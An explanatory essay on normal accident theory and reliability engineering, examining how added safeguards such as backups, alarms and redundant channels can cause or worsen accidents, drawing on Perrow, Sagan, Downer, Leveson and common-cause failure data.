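# How added safeguards can cause accidents: normal accident theory and the evidence

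## What it means for a safeguard to cause an accident

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have accidents that nobody foresaw, however carefully people build and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the political scientist Scott Sagan extended it to nuclear weapons. Both argued that backups, alarms and other safety devices can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports in *Fermi* that in October 1966 a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel subassemblies began to melt. Lochbaum (2013) explains in *Meltdown Proof* that the plate was a late safety upgrade, meant to spread out molten fuel if the core ever melted.

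### The basic terms

A safeguard is any device, rule, person or test added to prevent or limit harm. Smoke alarms, speed limits, lifeguards and driving tests are all safeguards. When several safeguards are arranged one behind another, each is called a safety layer.

Redundancy means having more than one component or person able to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Downer (2009) pointed out in *When Failure is an Option* that the word suggests waste in everyday speech, but engineers associate it with safety. The extra component may share the work all the time, like an airliner's second engine, or sit idle until needed, like a backup generator.

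Defense in depth means placing several different safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could cause. A household has defense in depth against fire if it has a fireguard, a smoke alarm, an extinguisher and a clear way out, whereas a second fireguard alone would add only redundancy. In the nuclear industry, the NRC's *Defense in depth* defines the aim as "multiple independent and redundant layers", arranged so that safety never depends on a single layer.

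Perrow's theory adds two properties of whole systems. One is interactive complexity, the potential for parts of a system to affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand. Perrow illustrates this with a morning on which someone fails to get to an interview. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a short guide to the book, lists the mishaps: a coffee pot cracks, the car keys are locked inside, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and has a backup. But the backups fail together, through connections between coffee and keys, or buses and generators, that the person had no reason to think about.

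A tightly coupled system has so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Cars driving bumper to bumper are tightly coupled, because when one driver stops suddenly, the drivers behind must too. Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gave the university as an example of a complex system with plenty of slack, where a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. Engineers understand well enough how one part affects the next, but they cannot isolate a part from the rest once it gives way.

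According to Perrow's theory, systems with both properties will sooner or later have a "normal accident". In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) calls these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, but he accepts that they are rare: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Sagan calls it a common-mode error. For example, two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket will both fail to ring after a power cut. Downer describes a case from 1982, when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The aviation industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. After the aircraft glided down out of the ash, the crew restarted the engines and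 landed safely.

### Why people add layers

Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, argued for layers of safeguards on the grounds that knowledge of reactors is imperfect, that unexpected events may still occur, and that even an expected event may take an unexpected course. An additional layer offers some protection against a mistake in the others, even if nobody knows beforehand what the mistake is. This is a serious argument, and it responds to the same concern about unforeseen events that motivates Perrow's theory.

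Engineers also know that copies of a component may fail together, and they try to prevent it. Drouin uses pumps to explain how. Redundancy means the plant has several pumps instead of one. Independence means each pump has its own piping and compartment, so that a burst pipe or a flooded room does not disable them all. Diversity means some pumps run on electric motors and others on steam. In Downer's example, a component that fails one time in ten thousand is paired with an equally reliable backup. If the two are completely separate, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred million.

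The best-known picture of layered safety comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Every slice has holes, which open, close and move as equipment wears and people tire. A hazard usually gets through one slice and stops at the next, and it harms people only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies the comparison to surgery on the wrong side of the body. Its slices include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that surgeon and patient sign the correct site when they first meet, and a check of that mark in the operating room. Reason thought that layers mostly work very well.

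The simple version of the Swiss cheese model assumes that the slices, which represent safeguards, do not affect one another. This assumption matters for everything Perrow and Sagan argued. If it holds, a safeguard can fail to stop an accident but cannot cause one, so adding a safeguard cannot make the system less safe.

Real safeguards take up space, draw power, need maintenance and compete for people's attention, so an added layer may not work as its designers assumed. If a shared cause defeats several layers at once, the extra layer gives less protection than expected, but that alone does not make it harmful. For example, if two alarm clocks are plugged into the same dead socket, the sleeper is no worse off than with one. But the second clock does harm if the sleeper turned down a friend's offer to telephone because he trusted in having two. An extra layer can also create a new hazard or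 weaken the layer next to it, which may increase the total risk.

Reason's account allows for this, because adding a safeguard is one of the decisions it covers. Reason argues that decisions by designers, builders and managers, even sound ones, can create weaknesses that lie dormant for years, and he counts untrustworthy alarms among these weaknesses.

### Failing to stop an accident and causing one

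A safeguard causes an accident if the accident would not have happened without it. For example, a smoke alarm can start a fire when its wiring overheats, which is the kind of failure Perrow and Sagan had in mind. A smoke alarm with a dead battery also fails, but the house would have burned even if the alarm had never been installed.

Fermi 1 clearly passes this test, since without the plate there would have been nothing to break loose. The 1982 flight fails it because the ash caused the loss of power. The spare engines did not help, but an aircraft with fewer engines would have lost power too.

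Some safeguards worsen an accident that they did not start. The test for these is whether the harm would have been as great without the safeguard. Perrow describes a fire aboard the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* near New Orleans, which began after the ship scraped a sunken wreck and oil leaked into the engine room. The crew sprayed water on the fire, perhaps not realizing that oil was burning. The water spread the oil and broke it into finer, more flammable particles.

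A safeguard that passes the test is not always the main cause of the accident, or the one most worth fixing, because accidents usually have several necessary causes. At Fermi 1, the loose plate and a missed warning were both causes. Workers had noticed abnormally high coolant temperatures months before the fuel melted, and Lochbaum argues that a proper investigation then could have prevented the damage.

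The test is also harder to apply when a safeguard works through people's behavior. Suppose a skier buys a helmet, feels safer, skis faster and breaks a leg. The helmet worked, but the skier might not have fallen without it. Sagan calls this response overcompensation. An investigator would have to judge how the skier would have behaved without the helmet, which is much more speculative than imagining a reactor without one of its plates.

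Not every accident that a safeguard causes is a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Tests of a new safety system helped produce the 1986 Chernobyl meltdown, according to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999). But in *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) blamed Chernobyl on management failures and did not count it as a normal accident. The term covers only cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe but unexpected interactions still bring the system down.

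### Three claims of increasing strength

Writers on this subject make at least three different claims, which are easy to run together:

1. A safeguard can cause an accident.
2. A safeguard can raise total risk.
3. Adding safeguards to complex, tightly coupled systems generally fails to make them safer.

A single clear case, such as Fermi 1, is enough to prove that a safeguard can cause an accident, but not that safeguards raise total risk. Seat belts may trap some drivers in sinking cars and still save far more than they trap. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, does make a claim about total risk, warning that extra guards at nuclear sites can backfire by "increasing the risks they are designed to reduce". His warning leaves open how often this happens.

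The boldest version of the claim is in the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, which says that the conventional approach of building in more warnings and safeguards "fails" because complexity makes failures inevitable. Perrow's earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), is more careful. It grants that safety systems, backups and good training all help to prevent accidents, but adds that "the complexity of systems outruns all controls". On one reading, this means only that safeguards will never bring the number of accidents to zero. Drouin, writing for the regulator, would hardly disagree, having given unexpected events as the reason for using layers of safeguards. The disputed reading is that more safeguards leave such systems no safer than before. The inevitability of accidents doesn't support that reading, because a system that is certain to fail eventually can still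 fail half as often as it used to.

### Net effect

Induced risk is the risk of accidents that would not have happened without the safeguard. A safeguard's net effect is the risk it removes minus the risk it induces, so a positive net effect means the system became safer. Both risks must be measured on the same scale, such as expected deaths per year, because a safeguard may prevent many small injuries but make a rare catastrophe more likely.

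Downer gives an invented example in which extra engines make an aircraft less safe. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing all power without an explosion is about 0.8 percent and the chance of an explosion is about 2 percent. With four engines, total loss of power becomes almost impossible, but the chance of an explosion rises to nearly 4 percent. The extra pair removes about 0.8 percentage points of risk and adds about 2, so the aircraft is safer with two engines. Real engines are far more reliable, but Downer notes that Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777 using very different probabilities.

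The example also shows that whether an added safeguard reduces or increases risk overall depends on what is already in place. A second engine makes a single-engine aircraft much safer. By the fourth engine, there is little risk left to remove, but each new engine is as likely to explode as the first.

### What the evidence can and cannot establish

Investigators can often reconstruct an accident closely enough to say whether it would have happened without a particular safeguard. But they can't work out the safeguard's net effect from accident reports alone, because the reports don't count the accidents it prevented. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year and installs a safeguard that prevents 90 of them but causes 5 new ones. The industry now has 85 fewer accidents a year, but the safeguard caused a third of the 15 that remain, so it would seem dangerous to someone who read only the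 reports. The more of the original accidents it prevents, the larger the share of the remaining accidents it causes.

Information is missing about accidents that did not happen. Reason observed that successful outcomes rarely attract attention. Perrow made a related complaint that when investigators find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody looks at the plants that had both and no accident. The complaint also applies to accidents that investigators trace to safeguards. Without knowing how many plants had the same device and ran for years without an accident, nobody can say whether it raised the total risk, let alone whether safeguards in general do.

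Other kinds of evidence fill parts of this gap. Cold War archives widen the sample by including near misses as well as accidents, though they also rarely record the days when a safeguard worked without incident. Reliability models can show when an extra safeguard would raise total risk. For example, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as its managers added guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses about how adding guards can go wrong. Such a simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not whether any real site resembles the model.

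Studies of operators can measure how people respond to floods of alarms, and behavioral experiments with comparison groups can test whether people take less care when they feel protected. Each examines only one step between a safeguard and an accident, and usually doesn't count accidents. Research on AI systems has an unusual advantage because experimenters can run the same task many times with and without a safeguard. Reports of incidents with AI products in use, however, have the same limitation as other accident reports.

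Engineering measurements come closest to showing a safeguard's net effect when researchers can count both the people a device saved and the people it harmed. The result is specific to that device and setting. The most direct evidence on whether adding safeguards generally fails is the long-run record of whole industries, which can show whether serious accidents became rarer as safeguards were added. But designs, training and regulation changed over the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the safeguards.

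## The theoretical argument: Perrow, Sagan and their critics

Accident reports can't settle whether safeguards generally fail in complex, tightly coupled systems, but Perrow gave a reason to expect failure that does not depend on counting accidents. He developed it in *Normal Accidents*, which came out in 1984, through cases from reactors, chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams and spacecraft. Reduced to its steps, the argument has six premises:

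1. Parts, procedures and people in any large system fail from time to time, however careful its designers are.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot understand for some time.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can understand it or improvise a remedy.
4. Adding safeguards does not break this pattern, because each one is another part that can fail, affect other parts and hide what the system is doing.
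5. Better training, quality control and organization make these accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.
6. With some technologies a single accident could be catastrophic, and society could do without the technology at an acceptable cost.

Perrow concluded that society should abandon those technologies rather than keep adding safeguards to them. Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that unforeseen accidents will eventually happen. Perrow uses premise 4 to answer the natural objection that backups and alarms will prevent them. Most of the later dispute concerns this premise.

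### Complexity and coupling

Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which happen in an expected order or at least in plain view. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the crane operator knows what is about to happen, although nobody planned it. Operators get no such warning of complex interactions. Piccard (2011), in *Book Review Normal Accidents*, retells one of Perrow's cases, in which workers at a nuclear plant opened a faucet to get cleaning water and let radioactive gas into the building. The gas had an open path through the pipes because nobody had yet set the other valves correctly.

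Systems differ in degree. Most interactions are linear even in a nuclear plant, and Piccard suggests that a system prone to normal accidents might have 90 percent linear interactions where a safer one has 99 percent. Complexity in this sense has little to do with advanced technology. Perrow classed F-16 fighter production as linear, for example.

Tightly coupled processes allow little slack and no delay, their steps come in a fixed order, and they can reach their goal in only one way. This makes it harder to recover safely from a failure. People running a loosely coupled system can find a substitute on the spot, but in a tightly coupled one the designers must have planned the substitute beforehand, which is hard when the failures that matter are the ones they did not foresee. Perrow allowed for exceptions. At Three Mile Island, operators kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for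 the job, one of which ran for days.

Perrow also called a normal accident a system accident, and he defined it narrowly as the unanticipated interaction of several failures. If one failure leads to the next in a sequence that designers could expect, he called the result a component failure accident. System accidents are a small minority. US nuclear plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year. According to Piccard, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents.

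### How a safety device adds connections and hides trouble

One of Perrow's examples is a check valve, which lets fluid pass from one tank to another but not back. The first tank normally has the higher pressure, so the valve is almost always open. Piccard explains that when the pressure reverses, debris or corrosion may have jammed it open, or it may close correctly and then stick, blocking the normal flow. A valve that jams open is no worse than a plain pipe unless someone was relying on it, but one that sticks shut adds a fault that a plain pipe could not have.

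Some safety devices do harm by acting when nothing is wrong. Perrow cites an engineer's account of a Ranger space probe that had lost its power supplies by the time it reached the Moon, because a testing circuit added for safety had short-circuited and drained them. The engineer added that more redundancy means more chances of false activation. If any one of ten detectors can shut down a machine, and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of a needless shutdown that year is nearly 10 percent.

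Perrow also drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-cause failures on "adding complexity to system designs". Engineers often add that complexity to prevent these failures. Hagen complained that when the new parts fail together, the proposed remedy is to add more parts.

Backups can conceal how close a system is to failure. Downer describes the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had one slide that did most of the work and another in reserve. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that the reserve slide could fail without anyone noticing. The aircraft might then fly for long periods with no backup.

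A warning device creates a different doubt, because operators must decide whether the danger is real or the device is broken. At the Indian Point 2 nuclear plant in New York in 1980, staff thought a high-water warning light was malfunctioning. According to Piccard, 100,000 gallons collected over several days and covered the lowest nine feet of the reactor vessel. Both pumps that should have removed the water had failed, one with a blown fuse and the other with a stuck float.

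The loose plate at Fermi 1 was not on the plant's blueprints, so it too was hidden from the people who had to work out what was wrong. Yet Perrow classed Fermi 1, the best-known case of a safeguard causing an accident, as a component failure accident rather than a normal accident. The case supports premise 4 but provides little evidence about whether complexity and coupling make safeguards more dangerous.

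### Why Perrow would abandon some technologies

Perrow thought that training and quality control could never be enough, mainly because complexity and tight coupling place conflicting demands on who should be in charge. Complexity requires operators who are free to make their own diagnosis, because the manual may not cover what is happening. Tight coupling requires fast, unquestioning obedience to a plan, because one operator's improvisation immediately affects everyone else. Perrow wrote that after going over the problem repeatedly, "we could not find a way to have both". The high reliability school thinks that some organizations have managed to combine the two.

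He then weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. According to Piccard, Perrow would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerated chemical plants, mining and air traffic control while trying to improve them. Chemical plants are both complex and tightly coupled on Perrow's own chart, so he did not reject technologies for these two properties alone. The decision to abandon a technology depends on premise 6, the judgment about catastrophe and cost.

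People can accept everything Perrow said about safeguards and still challenge that judgment. Piccard notes that Perrow set aside the main harms of burning fossil fuels, on the grounds that they are diffuse and happen by design, not by accident. But coal was one of the main alternatives to nuclear power, so its routine harms belong in the comparison. Perrow's partial answer was that counting deaths per unit of electricity misses the worst aspects of a nuclear disaster, which could destroy a whole community at once and contaminate land for generations.

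### Sagan's three pathways

Perrow's examples of harmful safeguards are mostly pieces of equipment. Sagan paid more attention to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which he wrote after the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways that adding guards, or backups of any kind, can make a system less safe. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints the main passages.

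The first problem is common-mode error. An extra component may share a weakness with the others, but Sagan's more troubling point is that it may introduce the fault that destroys the whole system. An added engine can catch fire and destroy the aircraft, and an added guard can turn out to be working for the attackers. This strengthens premise 4 by showing that a new safeguard can disable the old ones as well as fail itself. It also makes the premise easier to test, since engineers can estimate how often engines explode. But Sagan warned that in more complex systems the probabilities are so small and so hard to predict that designers may not know when to stop adding devices.

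Social shirking occurs because people, unlike pumps, know they have backups and may rely on them. In *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar, Sagan gave the example of an American bomber that flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in August 2007 with six nuclear-armed missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional. Sagan wrote that nobody had double-checked because everyone assumed someone else would. Shirking strengthens premise 5, the claim that better organization cannot rule out accidents, because quality control consists largely of people checking one another's work.

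But shirking has to be severe before an extra checker makes things worse. Suppose one inspector catches 90 percent of faults. If adding a second makes both slacken until each catches only 70 percent, together they still catch 91 percent, provided that their misses are independent. The pair does worse than the single inspector only if each falls below about 68 percent. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that shirking helped to explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, on which more than 100 reviewers had missed switches installed upside down. With so many reviewers, shirking seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. They probably also shared a blind spot, which would be a common-mode error.

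Overcompensation, the third pathway, strengthens premise 3, which concerns tight coupling. People who speed up because they feel safer use up the slack that the safeguard was meant to provide. Perrow had noticed something similar at ski resorts. As equipment and slopes became safer, the resorts advertised to beginners, who had more accidents themselves and ran into experienced skiers. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guarded site, overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site in a state where a common-mode error could easily do damage.

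Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The joint had two O-rings, so that the second would seal it if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster, worried that the cold would make the first ring slow to seal. Sagan reports that four senior Thiokol managers favored a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. They then approved the launch, and the cold disabled both rings.

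Whether the second ring caused the accident depends on what the managers would have done without it, and explanations of their decision differ. The official inquiry put much of the blame on pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's rules and engineering culture had gradually made the risk seem acceptable. Perrow disagreed with Vaughan and argued that managers simply used their power to override engineers who objected. If Perrow is right, the second ring may have been mainly an excuse, and the managers might have launched without it. The case is therefore weaker evidence for overcompensation than Sagan's account suggests.

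### Workers who defeat safeguards and workers who lean on them

Norman added a fourth reason to Sagan's three and named it the "Dedicated Worker problem". A safeguard that gets in the way of the job gives the most conscientious workers a motive to defeat it. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and post long passwords where they can find them. Norman pointed out that these workers are certain to face a deadline but unlikely to face the danger on any given day. Something similar had happened on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the tanker whose crew spread the fire with their hoses. Perrow mentions that someone had tied open an important fire door, which let the fire spread further.

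A defeated safeguard raises the risk only if somebody was relying on it or the workaround is more dangerous than the practice the safeguard replaced. For instance, a long password on a note beside the screen may be easier to steal than a short one the worker could have remembered.

Workers may also rely on a safeguard more heavily than its designer intended. Carroll (2004) distinguished design logic from operating logic in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*. As Ghaffarzadegan summarizes him, Carroll thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe. For example, a designer may install a second pump in case the first breaks. The crew may find that the second pump lets them repair the first without stopping the plant, and after a while one working pump may seem normal. This is reasonable behavior, since easier maintenance is one of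 the recognized benefits of redundancy, but the designer's safety calculation is still based on two pumps.

### Has Sagan overstated the pitfalls?

Yellman (2006) argued in *Redundancy in Designs* that he had. Yellman divided related failures into two kinds. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes others to fail, as when an exploding engine destroys its neighbors. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the parts disables them together, as volcanic ash did to the engines on the 1982 flight over the Indian Ocean.

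The distinction weakens part of Sagan's case, because an outside cause such as the ash would have stopped two engines as surely as four. An added part increases the danger when the trouble starts in that part, or when people behave differently because it is there. Many of the common-mode errors that writers cite against redundancy meet neither condition.

Yellman knew that backups have limits, and his earlier paper, *Redundancy Killers*, covered how much related failures can degrade safety and how engineers can assess the loss. He disagreed with Sagan about emphasis, and reasoning alone can't resolve the disagreement because the answer depends on how strong each effect is in practice. Bunn (2004) observed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments amount to a warning and do not show that more guards would bring no benefit.

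### Downer's regress

Another difficulty with backups is that something has to decide which of them to trust and when to use them. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed in 1956 that engineers could build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. That requires another device to compare the answers. Likewise, Downer explains that when an airliner loses an engine, an electronic supervisory system detects the failure, cuts off the engine's fuel, adjusts the rudder and makes up for the missing thrust.

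Downer argues that this redundancy management leads to a regress. The manager is as critical as the most critical job it oversees, since an error in the manager can leave a good backup idle or switch off a working part. If engineers add a second manager in case the first fails, they need something to choose between the two, and that is critical too. The series has to end somewhere in a mechanism without a backup. According to a 1993 report to the FAA that Downer quotes, some of these core mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

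In Downer's example, a component and its backup each fail one time in 10,000, and both fail together one time in 100 million, but only if the manager is perfect. If the manager fails one time in a million and disables both components when it does, the system fails about one time in a million. That is a hundred times less often than a single component, but a hundred times more often than if the manager were perfect. If the manager fails one time in 1,000, the system fails ten times as often as a single component with no backup.

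Designers therefore try to make the manager much simpler than the things it manages. Downer doubts that this always works, because it can be hard to tell which of two disagreeing systems is wrong, and managers tend to become complicated when they are designed to do so. The job can instead be given to a person, but pilots depend on instruments that can also fail, and they make mistakes. In January 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 with one damaged engine shut down the wrong one, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Regulators sometimes avoid the problem by not classifying the manager as safety-critical, so that nobody has to prove how reliable it is.

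The regress affects some kinds of redundancy more than others. Downer mentions that airframes have several paths for carrying the load. If one cracks, the others take the strain without anyone deciding anything, although inspectors still need to find the crack. Where redundancy needs a manager, the regress limits how much safety backups can add, but they can still add a great deal. The regress also means that even the most heavily backed-up system depends on at least one part that engineers must make reliable in some other way.

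### Simpler designs as an alternative

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) made the strongest reply to Perrow in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They found his criticism of redundancy "very compelling" and retold the story of Fermi 1 to support it, but objected that redundancy is "the only engineering solution he considers". Many safety measures don't make a system more complex, so Perrow's pessimism doesn't follow.

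Designers can remove a hazard by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, and they can leave out parts that the system doesn't need. They can shape electrical connectors so that the wrong plug won't fit, which prevents a mistake without an alarm or an inspector. They can also loosen the coupling. Dulac and colleagues describe how air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how one sector affects the next, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. They rank redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safer, relying on an earlier book by Leveson.

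*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a companion article by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), explains that redundancy often doesn't prevent accidents because it protects against parts that break at random, while accidents in complex systems often happen when every part works as specified but the design is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs produced a stray signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Engineers had known the legs would produce this signal. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, and a second computer with the same software would have shut down the engines too.

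### How much of Perrow's conclusion survives

The charge that Perrow considered only redundancy is somewhat unfair. He credited better organization and technical fixes with making air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, notes that Perrow raised the possibility of reducing coupling but did not dwell on it. Perrow returned to the idea in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), where he recommended splitting systems into units connected by monitored links, even if that made them somewhat less efficient.

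The logical point still stands. Premise 4 is true of many safeguards, but it covers only measures that add something to the system, so it gives no reason to think that removing a hazard or a connection will fail. Even a safeguard that adds complexity can make the system safer overall, as an aircraft's second engine does.

Some of the alternatives also have Perrow's problem. Dulac and colleagues include monitoring and interlocks in their list. An interlock, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open, is an extra part that can stick or act at the wrong time. They also mention lifeboats, which save passengers whatever made the ship sink. Lifeboats are a good answer to the worry about unforeseen accidents, but they are also an added safeguard. Premise 4 applies to all the alternatives except those that remove parts, remove hazards or separate one part from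 another.

Simplification also has limits. Leveson and colleagues concede that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. According to Piccard, Perrow thought it very likely that engineers could design somewhat better reactors, because the main American designs were enlarged versions of submarine reactors, which had to be light and responsive. But some coupling comes from physics. Any fission reactor keeps producing a great deal of heat for days after the chain reaction stops, and something has to carry that heat away. Leveson and colleagues answer that people should not confuse the natural properties of a nuclear reaction with those of the plant around it. A plant that could shed the heat for days without pumps or operators would be much less tightly coupled. Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear power therefore depends on which plants engineers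 can build and at what price.

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's classification of industries. They point out that nuclear weapons and aircraft are in his most accident-prone category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which Perrow rated as less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Part of this criticism does not apply to the theory, which predicts system accidents rather than accidents in general. Perrow judged that none of the mining accidents he described were system accidents. The critics also cite the high accident rates of chemical plants as evidence against him, although he placed those plants in the most accident-prone category.

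Perrow admitted a more serious problem in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have judged how complex and tightly coupled each system was partly from how often it had system accidents. If he did, the accident record cannot confirm the theory, because his ratings were partly based on that record. A fair test would require rating particular designs before looking at their accidents.

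Perrow's later advice on safeguards was milder than the argument of his book. In his 1999 article, he advised designing redundancy and other safety measures into a system from the start, arguing that those added later cause a disproportionate share of accidents. The plate at Fermi 1 fits that description. Showing that the pattern is general would require comparing the share of accidents that begin in late additions with the share of safeguards that are late additions.

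## Reliability models: when one more safeguard stops helping

Engineers use reliability models to judge whether a second pump or a fifth guard is one too many, which they can't determine from the arguments of Perrow and Sagan. These models use how often the parts fail to calculate how often the whole system will fail. The result often depends on one or two assumptions about how the parts affect each other.

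### The product rule

The simplest model applies to channels, which are complete copies of the equipment that can each do the whole job. If the channels fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. Two channels that each fail 1 time in 1,000 fail together 1 time in a million, and three fail together 1 time in a billion.

Engineers use the product rule both to choose a design and to prove that it is safe. Downer explains that the FAA expects every safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. Engineers can't check this by testing, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. But they can find out fairly quickly that a channel fails about once in 1,000 hours, and by the product rule three such channels together meet the target, a proof that is valid only if the channels fail independently.

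### Failures that channels share

Suppose that each channel fails 1 time in 1,000, but 10 percent of those failures have a cause that disables every channel at once. These shared failures happen 1 time in 10,000. Two channels fail at the same time from separate causes less than 1 time in a million, so their combined failure rate is still about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate the product rule predicts, but a tenth of the rate for a single channel. A third channel would add almost nothing, because it helps only against separate failures, though in this model an extra channel never makes the system less reliable.

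Engineers call the shared portion the beta factor, and they have often guessed it too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated it from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. Their estimates for valves, dampers, detectors and sensors ranged from 11 to 20 percent, where the industry's data handbook had given 5 to 7 percent. For emergency shutdown valves the figure was 12 percent instead of 5, so a pair would fail together more than twice as often as designers had calculated, though still only about an eighth as often as a single valve would fail. The averages are only a rough guide to any one plant, because some installations had no shared failures in equipment that often failed together elsewhere. The highest estimate, for fire dampers, is based on only 44 dangerous failures.

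Nuclear plants have lower figures for some equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026) that a failure to start has about a 1 percent chance of affecting both pumps in a motor-driven pair. For failures caused by the pumps' surroundings, such as heat or debris, the chance was about 3.5 percent. Common-cause events of all kinds at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. Separate failures may have become rarer too, so the share of failures with a common cause did not necessarily shrink. With fewer events, engineers also have less data for estimating that share.

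Backups can greatly reduce the risk of total failure even when the product rule badly underestimates that risk. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a training text for aircraft safety engineers, gives the service record of an airliner with three electrical channels. Each channel failed on about 1 flight in 1,000. All three failed together several hundred times as often as the product rule predicts. But the predicted rate was less than once in a billion flights, so total failure was still more than a thousand times rarer than the failure of a single channel. If 10 percent of the channel failures had disabled all three, total failure would have occurred on about 1 flight in 10,000.

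Part of the gap may have come from channels sharing work. When one fails, the others carry more load and become more likely to fail. If the extra load triples the surviving channel's failure rate, a pair will lose both channels three times as often.

A backup that fails under different conditions from the first unit is more useful than an identical one. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, give the example of sending both aircraft and tanks to destroy enemy armor. Bad weather may ground the aircraft and a spring thaw may trap the tanks in mud, but probably not at the same time. Suppose one unit succeeds 80 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails independently raises the chance of success to 96 percent. The chance rises to 100 percent if the second unit always works when the first fails, and stays at 80 if it always fails when the first does.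 Blanken and Lepore consider the second unit worth buying if the added chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the unit's cost. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, worked out a boundary that shows how much redundancy is worth having as shared failures become more common.

### When the extra part can destroy the system

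Adding a channel can raise the risk when the channel can fail in a way that disables the others. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe an electrical circuit that designers duplicated so that a motor would still run if one path failed to connect. A short circuit in either path disables the whole system, and two paths have more places where a short circuit can occur. Diodes, which let current flow only one way, can limit the damage, but they can fail too.

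The same trade-off made Downer's invented aircraft safer with two engines than with four. Suppose now that the engines are more reliable, and that on each flight an engine has a 0.01 chance of simply stopping and a 0.0001 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. As before, the engines fail independently and the aircraft can fly on one. In 10,000 flights, there would be about 101 losses with one engine, 3 with two or three engines, and 4 with four.

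In 10,000 flights, the second engine prevents about 99 losses from stopped engines and adds one explosion. With two engines, stopped engines cause only one loss in those 10,000 flights, so a third engine prevents about one loss and causes about one. In general, another engine helps only if the chance that all the others stop and it saves the aircraft is greater than the chance that it explodes. According to Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976), the mathematicians Barlow, Hunter and Proschan had already found the best number of units for systems whose parts can fail in two ways.

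The best number of engines also depends on how reliable each one is. If each engine stopped on 1 flight in 10 but exploded no more often than before, four engines would be the safest choice. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, notes that engине failures were more frequent in the early days of aviation. Designers gave aircraft three or four engines for long flights over water, and aircraft with two had to stay within 60 minutes of an emergency landing field. A safeguard that helps when equipment is unreliable may become harmful once the equipment improves.

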